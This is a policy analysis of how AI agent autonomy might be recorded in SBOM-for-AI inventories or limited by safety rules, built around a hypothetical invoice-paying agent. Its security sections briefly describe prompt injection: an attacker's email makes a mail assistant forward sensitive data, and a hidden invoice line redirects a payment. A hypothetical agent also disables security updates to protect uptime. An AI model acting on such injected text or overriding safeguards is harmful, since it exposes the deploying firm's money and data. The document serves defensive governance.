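# Regulating how autonomously AI systems act: cybersecurity inventories or separate safety requirements

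## What are autonomy, a software inventory and a safety requirement?

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments. Some agents ask a person before every step, while others work unattended. A system's level of autonomy is how far it may go on its own. Regulators have two instruments for addressing it. One is the cybersecurity inventory, a record of components or systems that organisations keep to find and fix weaknesses. The other is the safety requirement, a binding rule that a system must meet to limit harm. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, considered giving autonomy its own entry in the inventory it recommends for AI systems but decided against it.

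Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), the same kind of model that runs a chatbot. The LLM interprets the situation and picks the next step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, describes the other parts of an agent as external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning routine. An agent can act on its own output, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to act on.

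In a hypothetical example, two firms buy the same invoice-paying agent from the same supplier. The agent opens incoming mail, reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and prepares a bank transfer. Both firms use identical components, including the model version and the connection to the bank. In firm A a clerk approves every payment, while in firm B the agent pays invoices of up to 10,000 euros on its own and only larger ones go to a clerk. The supplier is usually called the provider of the system, and the two firms are called its deployers.

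### Autonomy, capability and access

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without its user's involvement. The user is whoever issues the request, which may be another AI agent. This is too loose for a regulator, because an agent that sought approval only from other software would count as less autonomous even though no person had reviewed anything. The definition also assumes that the developer decides how autonomous the agent is, whereas firms A and B decided this themselves after delivery. A level of autonomy is therefore better understood as how far a system can act without a person's involvement, given how the provider designed it and what the deployer permits.

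That is a different matter from capability, meaning what the system can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a narrow, simple task. Feng and colleagues make the point by holding everything else still. They describe a single agent with a fixed model, a fixed set of tools and one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and then sketch five ways of running it. In the least autonomous version the user does the research while the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code. In the most autonomous one the agent delivers a finished report without having asked anything. These are sketches and not measurements, but they are enough to show that the same machinery can run with very different amounts of human involvement. (Whether such a scale is exact enough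 to write into a rule is a harder problem.)

Capability and autonomy are not completely separate in practice. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability can influence autonomy. For example, no sensible firm would let an agent pay invoices on its own if it got one in ten wrong. A better model makes it more tempting to remove the clerk, but someone still has to decide to do so.

A system's access, meaning the tools, accounts and data it can use, is also distinct from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues, who call this agency, describe a hypothetical agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. It has high autonomy and almost no access. Another agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback has wide access and low autonomy.

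Security practitioners make much the same distinction. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of security risks in LLM applications, traces damaging actions by agents to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. In its example, an assistant summarises a person's email through a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The owner could have prevented the leak by installing a plug-in that only reads mail, logging the assistant in with read-only rights, or requiring a person to press "send" on every draft. Only the last of these changes the assistant's autonomy. In later advice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also lists autonomy, privileges and operational scope separately, and recommends starting with low-risk uses before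 expanding any of the three.

The categories can overlap. If firm A's bank refuses to release a transfer without the clerk's code, the firm has used a permission to set its agent's autonomy. But the two firms could have identical tools and bank access under either arrangement.

Firm A's clerk is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action before the system carries it out. Human oversight is a broader term for any arrangement that lets people monitor, interrupt or override a system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several forms of oversight, including live monitoring with the power to interrupt, mandatory approval at decision points, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Firm B has no human in the loop for payments below 10,000 euros, but it may still have oversight if somebody watches the payment log and can switch the agent off. This kind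 of oversight is more useful when the action is easy to reverse. An editor can quickly restore a badly altered document, but money sent to a fraudster may be gone before anyone reads the log.

### What a software inventory is for

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. The current reference text is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from thirteen other countries. It compares an SBOM to a nested list of ingredients, because components contain other components. Each entry gives, among other things, the component's name, producer and version, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file and changes if the file does.

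When someone discovers a flaw in a software component, an organisation ordinarily searches its software bills of materials (SBOMs) for that component and version to find which products contain it. CISA's aim is that an organisation should also be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect it if the component is not listed.

An attack in March 2026 shows why anyone would want this. LiteLLM is a free package that lets programs call different AI models through a common interface. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) classes it as an AI abstraction layer. Attackers published releases of it that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* identifies these releases as versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. They were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours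 and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public repository that distributes Python packages.

The next morning, a company running an invoice agent would have needed to know whether the agent contained LiteLLM, and in which version. An up-to-date SBOM would have let engineers find out with one search instead of checking all the installed software, including dependencies of other components. The SBOM would not have prevented the theft. It would also have had to be up to date, because PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version, so two copies of a product built on the same day could contain different versions of LiteLLM. CISA asks for a new SBOM with each new build or release for this sort of reason.

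A severe flaw made public in December 2021 gives some idea of how much work the lack of a list can create. The flaw was in Log4j, a free logging component that developers had embedded in thousands of other programs. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that there was no comprehensive list of who used Log4j or which software contained it. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. However, the board also consulted groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to locate Log4j. The board pointed to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version information and a lack of automation. The 2026 elements address much of this on paper, but CISA says that an SBOM alone is just data, which becomes useful when tools match it against other sources such as security advisories.

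An SBOM for AI also lists models, datasets and other parts specific to AI systems. For the invoice agent, the elements the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends would include the model's name, version and producer, a hash of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the origin of its training data and the security controls around it.

### Describing a system and setting it a condition

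An inventory describes a system, whereas a safety requirement sets a condition that the system must meet. An SBOM is defective if it omits a component or gives the wrong version, but not if it accurately lists a dangerous component. If a law prohibited agents from paying out more than 1,000 euros without a person's approval, Firm B would breach it as soon as its agent made an unapproved payment of 1,001 euros, even if all the firm's paperwork were accurate.

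A safety requirement in the full sense is a binding condition. An inventory can also be binding, and a condition can be voluntary. The G7 elements and CISA's are both voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as CISA notes, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to supply an SBOM as part of their technical documentation. That particular duty requires only a list. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sets a condition, which firm B arguably fails, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The guidance is not binding and carries no penalty.

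### Security and safety in an agent

Security means protecting against attackers, while safety means preventing harm from any cause, including error. The two soon become hard to separate in an agent that handles money.

A compromise is a familiar kind of security failure in which an attacker gains control of a system or part of it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under a trusted identity. The same guidance also covers harm without an attacker, such as an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The equivalent in firm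 B would be an agent that misses a decimal point, reads 95.00 euros as 9,500 and pays that amount.

Prompt injection falls between these. An attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction, such as a hidden line in an invoice directing payment to a new account. The payment then goes to the wrong account, even though nobody has broken into the system and the SBOM is still accurate because no component has changed.

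A clerk who sees a 9,500-euro bill for a box of paper has the same reason to refuse it in all three cases. Safety and security overlap here, and OWASP's definition of excessive agency includes this overlap because it covers damaging actions whatever caused the model to malfunction. Practitioners are growing more concerned about excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in the newer edition of the OWASP list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

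The overlap is only partial. A clerk who checks payments can't stop malware from copying the firm's passwords, as the LiteLLM releases did. An attacker who controls the agent's software can also skip the clerk's check if only that software enforces it. This is one reason OWASP advises putting authorisation in the downstream system, here the bank's, rather than leaving it to the model.

### What the list would show for the two firms

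Firms A and B would have the same SBOM, because the provider writes it before each firm sets its approval threshold. CISA allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code, although it may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. Even if the SBOM listed the settings file, it would not show that firm B's agent can pay up to 10,000 euros without approval. If a flaw were found in a shared component, the search would return both firms without marking firm B as more urgent. Yet an attacker could send ten payments of 9,900 euros (99,000 in total) from firm B without a clerk's approval, while firm A would require approval for the first one.

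There is a reasonable case for treating how autonomously AI systems act as a cybersecurity matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, partly because an agent's autonomy can amplify conventional cyber risks. However, the missed decimal point costs firm B 9,405 euros without any attacker, and there is no obvious reason why a framework built around attackers would address such an error.

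Knowing about firm B's arrangement does not restrain it. If a rule only required the firm to register its threshold, the firm could raise it to 50,000 euros tomorrow, provided it updated the entry. A cap would limit the threshold, but an incident response team might still not know which agents were making payments on their own below it. Which kind of rule should record the difference between the two firms, and which should limit it?

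## What did the G7 cybersecurity agencies decide about autonomy?

The G7 agencies left both questions open. In *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists 50 pieces of information that an SBOM for AI should contain, and a system's level of autonomy isn't among them. The group discusses autonomy in a single paragraph near the end.

### How the agencies drew up the list

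Italy set up the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group in 2024, during its G7 presidency. According to the chairs' statement, members met in Ottawa in May 2025 and endorsed a "food for thought" paper on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI. The group published it in June as *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper explained the purpose of such an inventory and outlined some broad clusters of information, leaving the details to later work.

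Experts from the agencies did that work between August 2025 and February 2026. Germany's BSI and Italy's ACN led it, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) credits them with negotiating the text. The other national agencies were France's ANSSI, Canada's Communications Security Establishment, CISA from the United States, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, and the European Commission collaborated. The participants made decisions by consensus in virtual and hybrid meetings, adding some clusters to the original set and removing others. The finished guidance appeared on 12 May 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* confirms.

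The elements are voluntary, but the agencies suggest that an SBOM for AI include all of them in addition to the ordinary SBOM elements. They accept that some industries or jurisdictions may need more. A provider can therefore record autonomy, and SPDX, one of the two widely used SBOM formats, already has a field for it.

The 50 elements fall into seven clusters. For the invoice agent they would hold roughly the following.

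| Cluster | Elements | What it would hold for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the SBOM, when and with which tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The agent's name, version and components, and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | The language model's name, producer, version, licence and hash |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Where the training data came from and whether it includes personal data |
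| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the agent, and a link to a list of hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime and response time |

### What a reader could infer about the invoice agent

If the agent's provider filled in every element carefully, the entry for system data flow would show data moving from the mailbox to the model and from the model to the bank, because the agencies' examples include the interfaces of any external services the system uses. A reader could conclude that the agent can start a payment. The entry might also show a branch leading to an approval screen, but the branch would look the same for both firms, because firm B uses that screen too, for invoices above 10,000 euros.

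The agencies mention tools only as examples within other elements. They list "tools used by the AI system" under infrastructure software, alongside firmware, package managers and runtime environments, so they may have meant ordinary supporting software rather than the tools through which an agent acts. If the phrase also covers an agent's tools, the SBOM would name the tool that prepares bank transfers. That would show what the agent can access, which is the same in both firms.

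For the intended application area, the provider would write "finance". The agencies also suggest stating whether the application works in real time. This has some bearing on autonomy, because no clerk can approve actions that take a few milliseconds each. But invoices usually allow days for payment, so the answer would not help show how autonomously this system acts.

Access controls are more promising. The agencies list them as an example under security controls, together with role-based access and "administrative measures". A bank's demand for the clerk's code would be an access control, and a full description of it would show that firm A's agent can't pay anyone on its own. The provider would not know about the arrangement, but firm A would, and the agencies address their guidance to deployers as well as developers. Firm A could therefore produce its own SBOM for AI and list the clerk's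 approval among its security controls, although the agencies don't ask for this in the guidance.

Only one of the 50 elements mentions decision making. Under system input/output properties, the agencies suggest a link to documentation "describing impacts on system decision making". This most likely means how different inputs affect what the system decides, such as whether a blurred scan leads the agent to misread an amount. It could also cover which decisions the system makes. Even then, the SBOM would only link to a document that somebody would have to read, which is little use to a security team checking several hundred products in an afternoon.

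The agencies describe all these examples as illustrative, so an omission from an SBOM for AI is much weaker evidence than a missing component in an ordinary SBOM. If an SBOM for AI mentions no approval step, the firm could still have a clerk who checks everything, as firm A does, or it could have no clerk.

### What the paragraph on autonomy does and does not establish

The group recognises that autonomy is relevant to cybersecurity but decided to "not explicitly call it out as a separate element". Autonomy is the only example it names of an element that might be useful in future. It expects a system's "level of decision making or autonomy" to become more relevant as AI agents develop. It adds that an entry for autonomy could help in assessing the impact of a damaging compromise, which for the invoice agent would mean marking firm B as the more urgent case. It also notes that jurisdictions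 may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

The group doesn't explicitly give a reason. The remark about jurisdictions comes directly after the decision, so most readers will take it as the reason, and the drafters may well have intended that. But it can't be the whole reason, because the same remark applies to elements that the group kept. In their executive summary, the agencies acknowledge that legal requirements in some jurisdictions may already cover certain items on the list. For example, they included models and datasets in the inventory even though the European Union's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to document theirs, an overlap that the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in its briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

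The agencies ask for uptime, response time and intended application area, even though none of these is a component. So the fact that autonomy isn't a component doesn't explain why they left it out.

Two other explanations are plausible, though the text directly supports neither. One is that the agencies worked by consensus, so a single determined agency could keep an element out even if all the others wanted it. The published guidance doesn't identify who favoured an autonomy entry or who, if anyone, opposed it. The other is that the agencies had no agreed way to express a level of autonomy. They offer no definition or scale, and they treat "decision making" and "autonomy" as more or less interchangeable. The two differ, since an agent that judges whether each invoice is genuine and then waits for a clerk makes many decisions with very little autonomy.

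The group declined to create a separate element for autonomy, but a provider can still describe autonomy inside an existing one, as firm A could under security controls. The group also keeps its list open to expansion, and ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops.

The group says only that governments "may" use safety requirements. It doesn't recommend one, point to an existing one or suggest what one should contain, and it had already placed the creation of new requirements outside the scope of its work. The paragraph is therefore not a G7 endorsement of safety rules for autonomous systems. The agencies do say that autonomy matters to cybersecurity, and some of them address it directly in the Australian-led guidance on agents.

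### What the agencies have published since

The working group met in Paris two weeks after the list was published. In its declaration of 27 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) commended the list and named regulation, policies and guidance as possible ways to reduce the cybersecurity risks to and from AI systems. The group discussed poisoned models, compromised software suppliers, leaks of sensitive data and attackers' growing use of automation, but didn't mention how autonomously an organisation's own AI systems act. It planned a second meeting for the fall, before the United States takes over its presidency for 2027, but the declaration gave no date for revising the list.

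The general SBOM minimum elements followed on 29 July 2026. CISA wrote them with agencies from every other G7 country except the UK, among others, so much the same organisations had a chance to return to the subject. They set out 17 data fields and six practices, none of which concerns autonomy. A short passage on AI accepts that AI systems may call for additional information, such as the contents of model cards and data cards, which are standard descriptions of a model or dataset. It then refers readers to the G7 list without adding anything to it. Because CISA and its partners placed extra elements for particular types of software outside the document's scope, their silence isn't a second decision against an autonomy entry. (They did remove an element called "access control", but it concerned who may see an SBOM, not what the software may do.)

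Under one of the six practices, an SBOM author who can't supply a required piece of information should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. If the agencies ever added an autonomy entry, the invoice agent's provider would presumably have to put "unknown" for each firm's payment threshold.

### How specialists received the list

Most of the early comment on the guidance was about matters other than autonomy. CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* quotes three specialists who welcomed the guidance, and none mentions autonomy. Daniel Bardenstein, chief executive of the security company Manifest Cyber, was concerned about how easily organisations could put it into practice. Dmitry Raidman, chief technology officer of Cybeats, estimated that it covers 80 to 90 per cent of what is needed, but thought it doesn't deal adequately with runtime,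 when a system is in operation. Both men have built tools that generate SBOMs for AI, so they have a stake in the idea's success.

Raidman's objection applies only partly to autonomy. An inventory compiled at release can't include what the invoice agent did this morning. But an inventory could include Firm B's 10,000-euro limit, since that setting stays the same until somebody changes it, as long as the firm kept the entry up to date.

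Morgan Lewis noted the missing autonomy element and called it a point worth monitoring as companies deploy more agents. The firm also expects the voluntary guidance to influence contracts, procurement rules and security questionnaires, which could then leave out autonomy too. A buyer who copied the seven clusters into a questionnaire would ask the invoice agent's provider about training data and uptime, but not about how much the agent can pay out without approval.

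Allan Friedman, who led work on SBOMs in the US government, objected to the word "minimum". He told CyberScoop that the document was valuable but listed potential elements, not minimum ones. A month later, in *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) contrasted it with the 2021 US document that first set minimum elements for SBOMs and included only what its drafters considered necessary. They argue that a list can hardly serve as a baseline if its own drafters call it "not mandatory".

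This is a little unfair, since CISA's 2026 minimum elements create no new requirements either. A document can define the least that an SBOM should contain without requiring anyone to produce one. But the dispute over the label affects the case for leaving autonomy out. A true minimum should include only what nearly every provider can supply, and providers may be unable to supply a level of autonomy that depends on the deployer's settings. If the list is instead a set of potentially useful information, as Friedman believes, the omission is harder to defend, because the group itself thought an autonomy entry could be useful.

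Friedman and Leiserson also give a clearer reason for omitting autonomy than the G7 agencies do, although they don't discuss the agencies' decision. They regard an AI bill of materials as a record of what goes into a system, and think it can't fully capture the system's state or behaviour at a given moment, particularly when agents start up on demand, act with delegated authority and disappear once a task is done. They leave out properties of a whole AI system that may be important but aren't mainly about its supply chain. Their own starting list has 21 fields, all about models and datasets, and is meant to accompany a full SBOM.

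Friedman and Leiserson also criticise the G7 agencies for drawing up the list without broad participation from industry and researchers, and for including some entries that are too open-ended for organisations to complete consistently. They single out security controls, where firm A would most naturally mention its clerk. One firm might write "human approval" there and another "payment workflow controls", and no search would reliably match the two. Friedman and Leiserson expect such fields to need a common vocabulary before software can process them. An autonomy field would need one too, because a provider can't enter a level until somebody has defined the levels.

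## Can autonomy be graded precisely enough for a rule?

Several scales of autonomy already exist, but they measure different things and so give the same agent different ratings. Inventory entries need an agreed scale, as do safety requirements that apply only above a certain level of autonomy. Lawmakers can sometimes avoid levels by writing the condition directly, such as a cap on payments made without approval, but they would then need a separate condition for every kind of action that worries them.

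### The user's role

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by what its user still has to do. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and runs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over its work at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent does the work but asks the user for preferences and expertise, and the user can pause it and request changes but may have no direct way to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, with access to the logs and an emergency off-switch.

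The clerks at both firms are approvers, since firm A's clerk signs off every payment and firm B's signs off the larger ones. Level 4 lets the user choose in advance which actions need approval, and firm B has chosen fewer. Both agents are therefore at level 4, despite the difference in what an attacker could take.

Feng and colleagues wrote the scale mainly to help developers design agents, so not separating these two firms is a minor flaw. They also note that adjacent levels can carry similar risks. For example, a level 4 agent that can earn money once its user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns money on its own.

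### The power to change goals

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, define autonomy much more narrowly in standard 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Under this standard, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that only works without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". SPDX's *IsoAutomationLevel* lists the standard's seven automation levels as fixed values for use in software inventories.

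| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not automated | The operator fully controls the system |
| 1 | Assistive automation | The system assists an operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | Some sub-functions are fully automated, but an external agent controls the system |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system proposes a strategy and carries out the approved plan, with an external agent ready to take over |
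| 4 | High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without external intervention |
| 5 | Full automation | The system performs its entire mission without external intervention |
| 6 | Autonomous | The system can change its goals or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight |

Firm A's agent fits level 2 or level 3, depending on whether a payment counts as a sub-function or as a plan that the clerk approves. One could even argue for level 4, because the agent reads and matches invoices without help, and those tasks are part of its mission. Firm B's agent is at level 4. If firm B removed its payment limit and dismissed the clerk, the agent would reach level 5, but it still wouldn't count as autonomous under the standard, because the firm would have set its goal. A law that used the standard's definition of "autonomous" would therefore cover neither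 firm, whatever their payment limits.

### The range of tasks

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.0, the system can do only what its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates. At A.1, it performs one automated task and the principal directly oversees the rest. At A.2, it performs a range of tasks, but the principal must remain ready to take control. At A.3, it does most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything by itself in certain circumstances and has oversight in all others. At A.5, it does everything without oversight.

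This scale does separate the firms. Firm A's agent does most of the work and leaves the critical decision to the clerk, so it is at A.3. Firm B's agent is at A.4, where the "certain circumstances" are invoices of up to 10,000 euros. But it would be at A.4 whether the limit were 10 euros or 10 million, because the scale doesn't measure how much is at stake.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel account for the stakes with a separate efficacy scale, which considers both how much an agent can change and the kind of environment it works in. The environment can be simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. The autonomy and efficacy scales are not fully independent. Removing the clerk at firm A would raise the agent's autonomy and also take it out of the mediated category. The agent would then be hard to place, because the physical category concerns tangible objects,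 which don't include bank transfers.

### Capability and permission

In July 2026, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil proposed grading what an agent can do separately from what its owner lets it do (*Separating Capability from Permission*). Their capability levels run from C1 to C5. A C1 system returns results when called, a C2 system reasons and advises, and a C3 system plans and uses tools to complete tasks that people define. A C4 agent can work out a multi-step plan from a goal, and a C5 agent can run an entire operation.

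The permission levels run from A1 to A5 (unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels). At A1 a person calls the agent for one task at a time, and at A2 the agent only gives advice. At A3 the agent acts, but its actions must be approved, be reversible or include a way to limit the damage. At A4 people set goals and constraints beforehand and don't approve individual actions. At A5 they set only policies.

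Assessors first establish the agent's capability, which puts a ceiling on its permission. A C3 agent, for example, can go no higher than A3. They then lower the permission if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems that ended up one level below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has C4 capability but only A3 permission, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has C3 capability but may only advise, because a wrong decision about equipment down a well is hard to undo.

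The invoice agent is probably C3 at both firms, since it follows a set sequence to complete a defined task. Firm A gives it A3 permission. Firm B's arrangement looks like A4, because nobody approves the small payments and the bank may be unable to recover them. A4 is above the ceiling for a C3 agent. Firm B could reply that its 10,000-euro cap limits damage, which would lower the arrangement to A3. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling.

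The more serious problem for a regulator is that the permission level depends on how much risk the company will accept, which the company judges with its own questionnaire. This works for a company governing itself, but two companies with identical agents and different risk tolerances could both apply the method correctly and reach different levels.

### Where the scales disagree

Another proposal fits the invoice agents better than any of these, perhaps because its author had business software in mind. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) sketches six levels for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body he heads. At level 0 the system only informs people. At level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 a person approves a plan or batch of actions. At level 3 the agent acts alone within set boundaries, such as a limit on expenses, and escalates anything outside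 them. At level 4 people only watch for anomalies, and at level 5 the system sets its own goals. Reavis presents this as a draft and says he is unsure whether it is worth developing.

| Scale | What it mainly measures | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4 | 4 |
| ISO/IEC | Share of the mission automated and, at the top, power to change goals | 2 or 3 | 4 |
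| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Range of tasks done independently | A.3 | A.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Permission, with capability as a ceiling | A3 (C3) | A3 or A4 (C3) |
| Reavis | What a person must approve | 1 | 3 |

If a law imposed extra duties on agents "at level 4 or above", it would cover both firms on Feng and colleagues' scale and neither on Reavis's. It would cover only firm B on the ISO/IEC scale and on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, coverage would depend on what counts as limiting damage, which is open to argument.

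Some autonomy scales would not account for the clerk. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) separates supervision from autonomy and grades autonomy by properties such as whether a system can adapt, cooperate or modify itself. The two firms run the same software, so they would get the same grade. Measuring those properties is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether a person must approve a payment.

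In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of an agent. They contrast OpenAI's emphasis on doing tasks independently with Anthropic's emphasis on models that direct their own processes and use of tools. A law could avoid this disagreement by applying to any AI system that can take a particular action, whatever its maker calls it.

### Declarations, code inspection and tests

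Once a law sets a scale, somebody has to place each system on it. Asking the provider is easiest, but the provider of the invoice agent doesn't know either firm's payment limit, and two honest providers could read the ISO/IEC definitions differently. Reavis asks what an audit of a claimed level would look like but leaves the question open. Zheng and colleagues want criteria clear enough for different reviewers to reach the same conclusion, but leave the question of how much reviewers' judgements vary to future work.

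Inspecting the code gives an assessor firmer evidence. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected ten applications that use AutoGen, a free framework for building agents. Three researchers read each application's source code without running it and scored the application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, whether it consults a person, and how easily someone can see what it is doing. Particular settings guided the scores. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and "never" earned the highest autonomy score on whether the application consults a person.

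Seven of the ten applications got the highest score for human involvement, which means the least involvement, and eight got the highest score for actions. The sample was small and included flexible platforms for developers, so these proportions don't describe agents in general. How far the three raters agreed matters more for a rule. Cihon and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or other frameworks, which makes the applications harder to score. An overall kappa of 0.64 is respectable for a pilot but would be worrying for a law with fines, because some firms' duties would depend on who read their code.

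The settings can also mislead. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks a person after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has configured an automatic reply. An inspector would find a payment threshold in the invoice agent's code, but each firm chooses its value. If firm A's bank enforced the clerk's approval, the agent's code wouldn't show it. An inspector would also have to check the deployer's configuration and the bank's controls.

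Feng and colleagues prefer to test a running agent. In their proposed "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then testers give it more and more help until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. If autonomy is a design choice, this test is better suited to showing how much autonomy an agent could handle than how much its owner has given it. A careless invoice agent that needed a lot of help would get a low grade even if firm B let it pay suppliers unattended. An excellent one would get a high grade even if the clerk normally had to approve its work, unless the testers kept that approval step in place.

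### Evidence from logs of real use

Logs record what agents and people actually do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from customers who build on its models. The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat.

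People also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. They would therefore appear to supervise less if a regulator counted approvals, but more if it counted interruptions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in, though it says experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input.

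For its other customers, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, such as a request to run code or send a message. In a sample of nearly a million, 73 per cent appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A Claude model made these classifications. Manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent is probably too high. The model may also have missed people who check results later in a customer's own system, which would lower the figure. It also scored each call's autonomy from 1 to 10, but without fixed criteria for each score. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

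More recent figures suggest that people are delegating larger pieces of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had delegated a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10 per cent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Running several agents complicates any measure based on time, because four agents working for 15 minutes each can do as much unattended work as one working for an hour.

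Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counted decisions and actions instead. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average. The study left out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. These are presumably among the most autonomous uses, which a regulator would want to know about first.

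All these figures come from companies measuring their own products, mostly in software development, where mistakes are relatively easy to find and reverse. They show that logs can be used to grade autonomy, but the grade depends on what one counts. Suppose firm B's agent pays 950 invoices in a month on its own, averaging 800 euros, and the clerk approves another 50 averaging 20,000. The agent has made 95 per cent of the payments alone, but these account for only 43 per cent of the money. The length of its turns would hardly matter, since a fraudulent payment takes seconds to send.

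### One agent at several levels

Firm B's agent acts alone on a 200-euro invoice but waits for the clerk before acting on a 12,000-euro one. A single autonomy grade for the agent is either too high for the second action or too low for the first. Reavis raises this problem and wonders how to allow for it without making his framework unwieldy.

The natural solution is to grade each permitted action instead of the whole system. Firm B's agent may read and match invoices unattended, may pay up to 10,000 euros unattended, and needs approval to pay more. Described this way, its position doesn't change between nine and ten, and it differs from firm A's agent only in the permission to pay up to 10,000 euros unattended. If a law still needs one figure for the whole agent, it could use the highest level that applies to any action with serious consequences.

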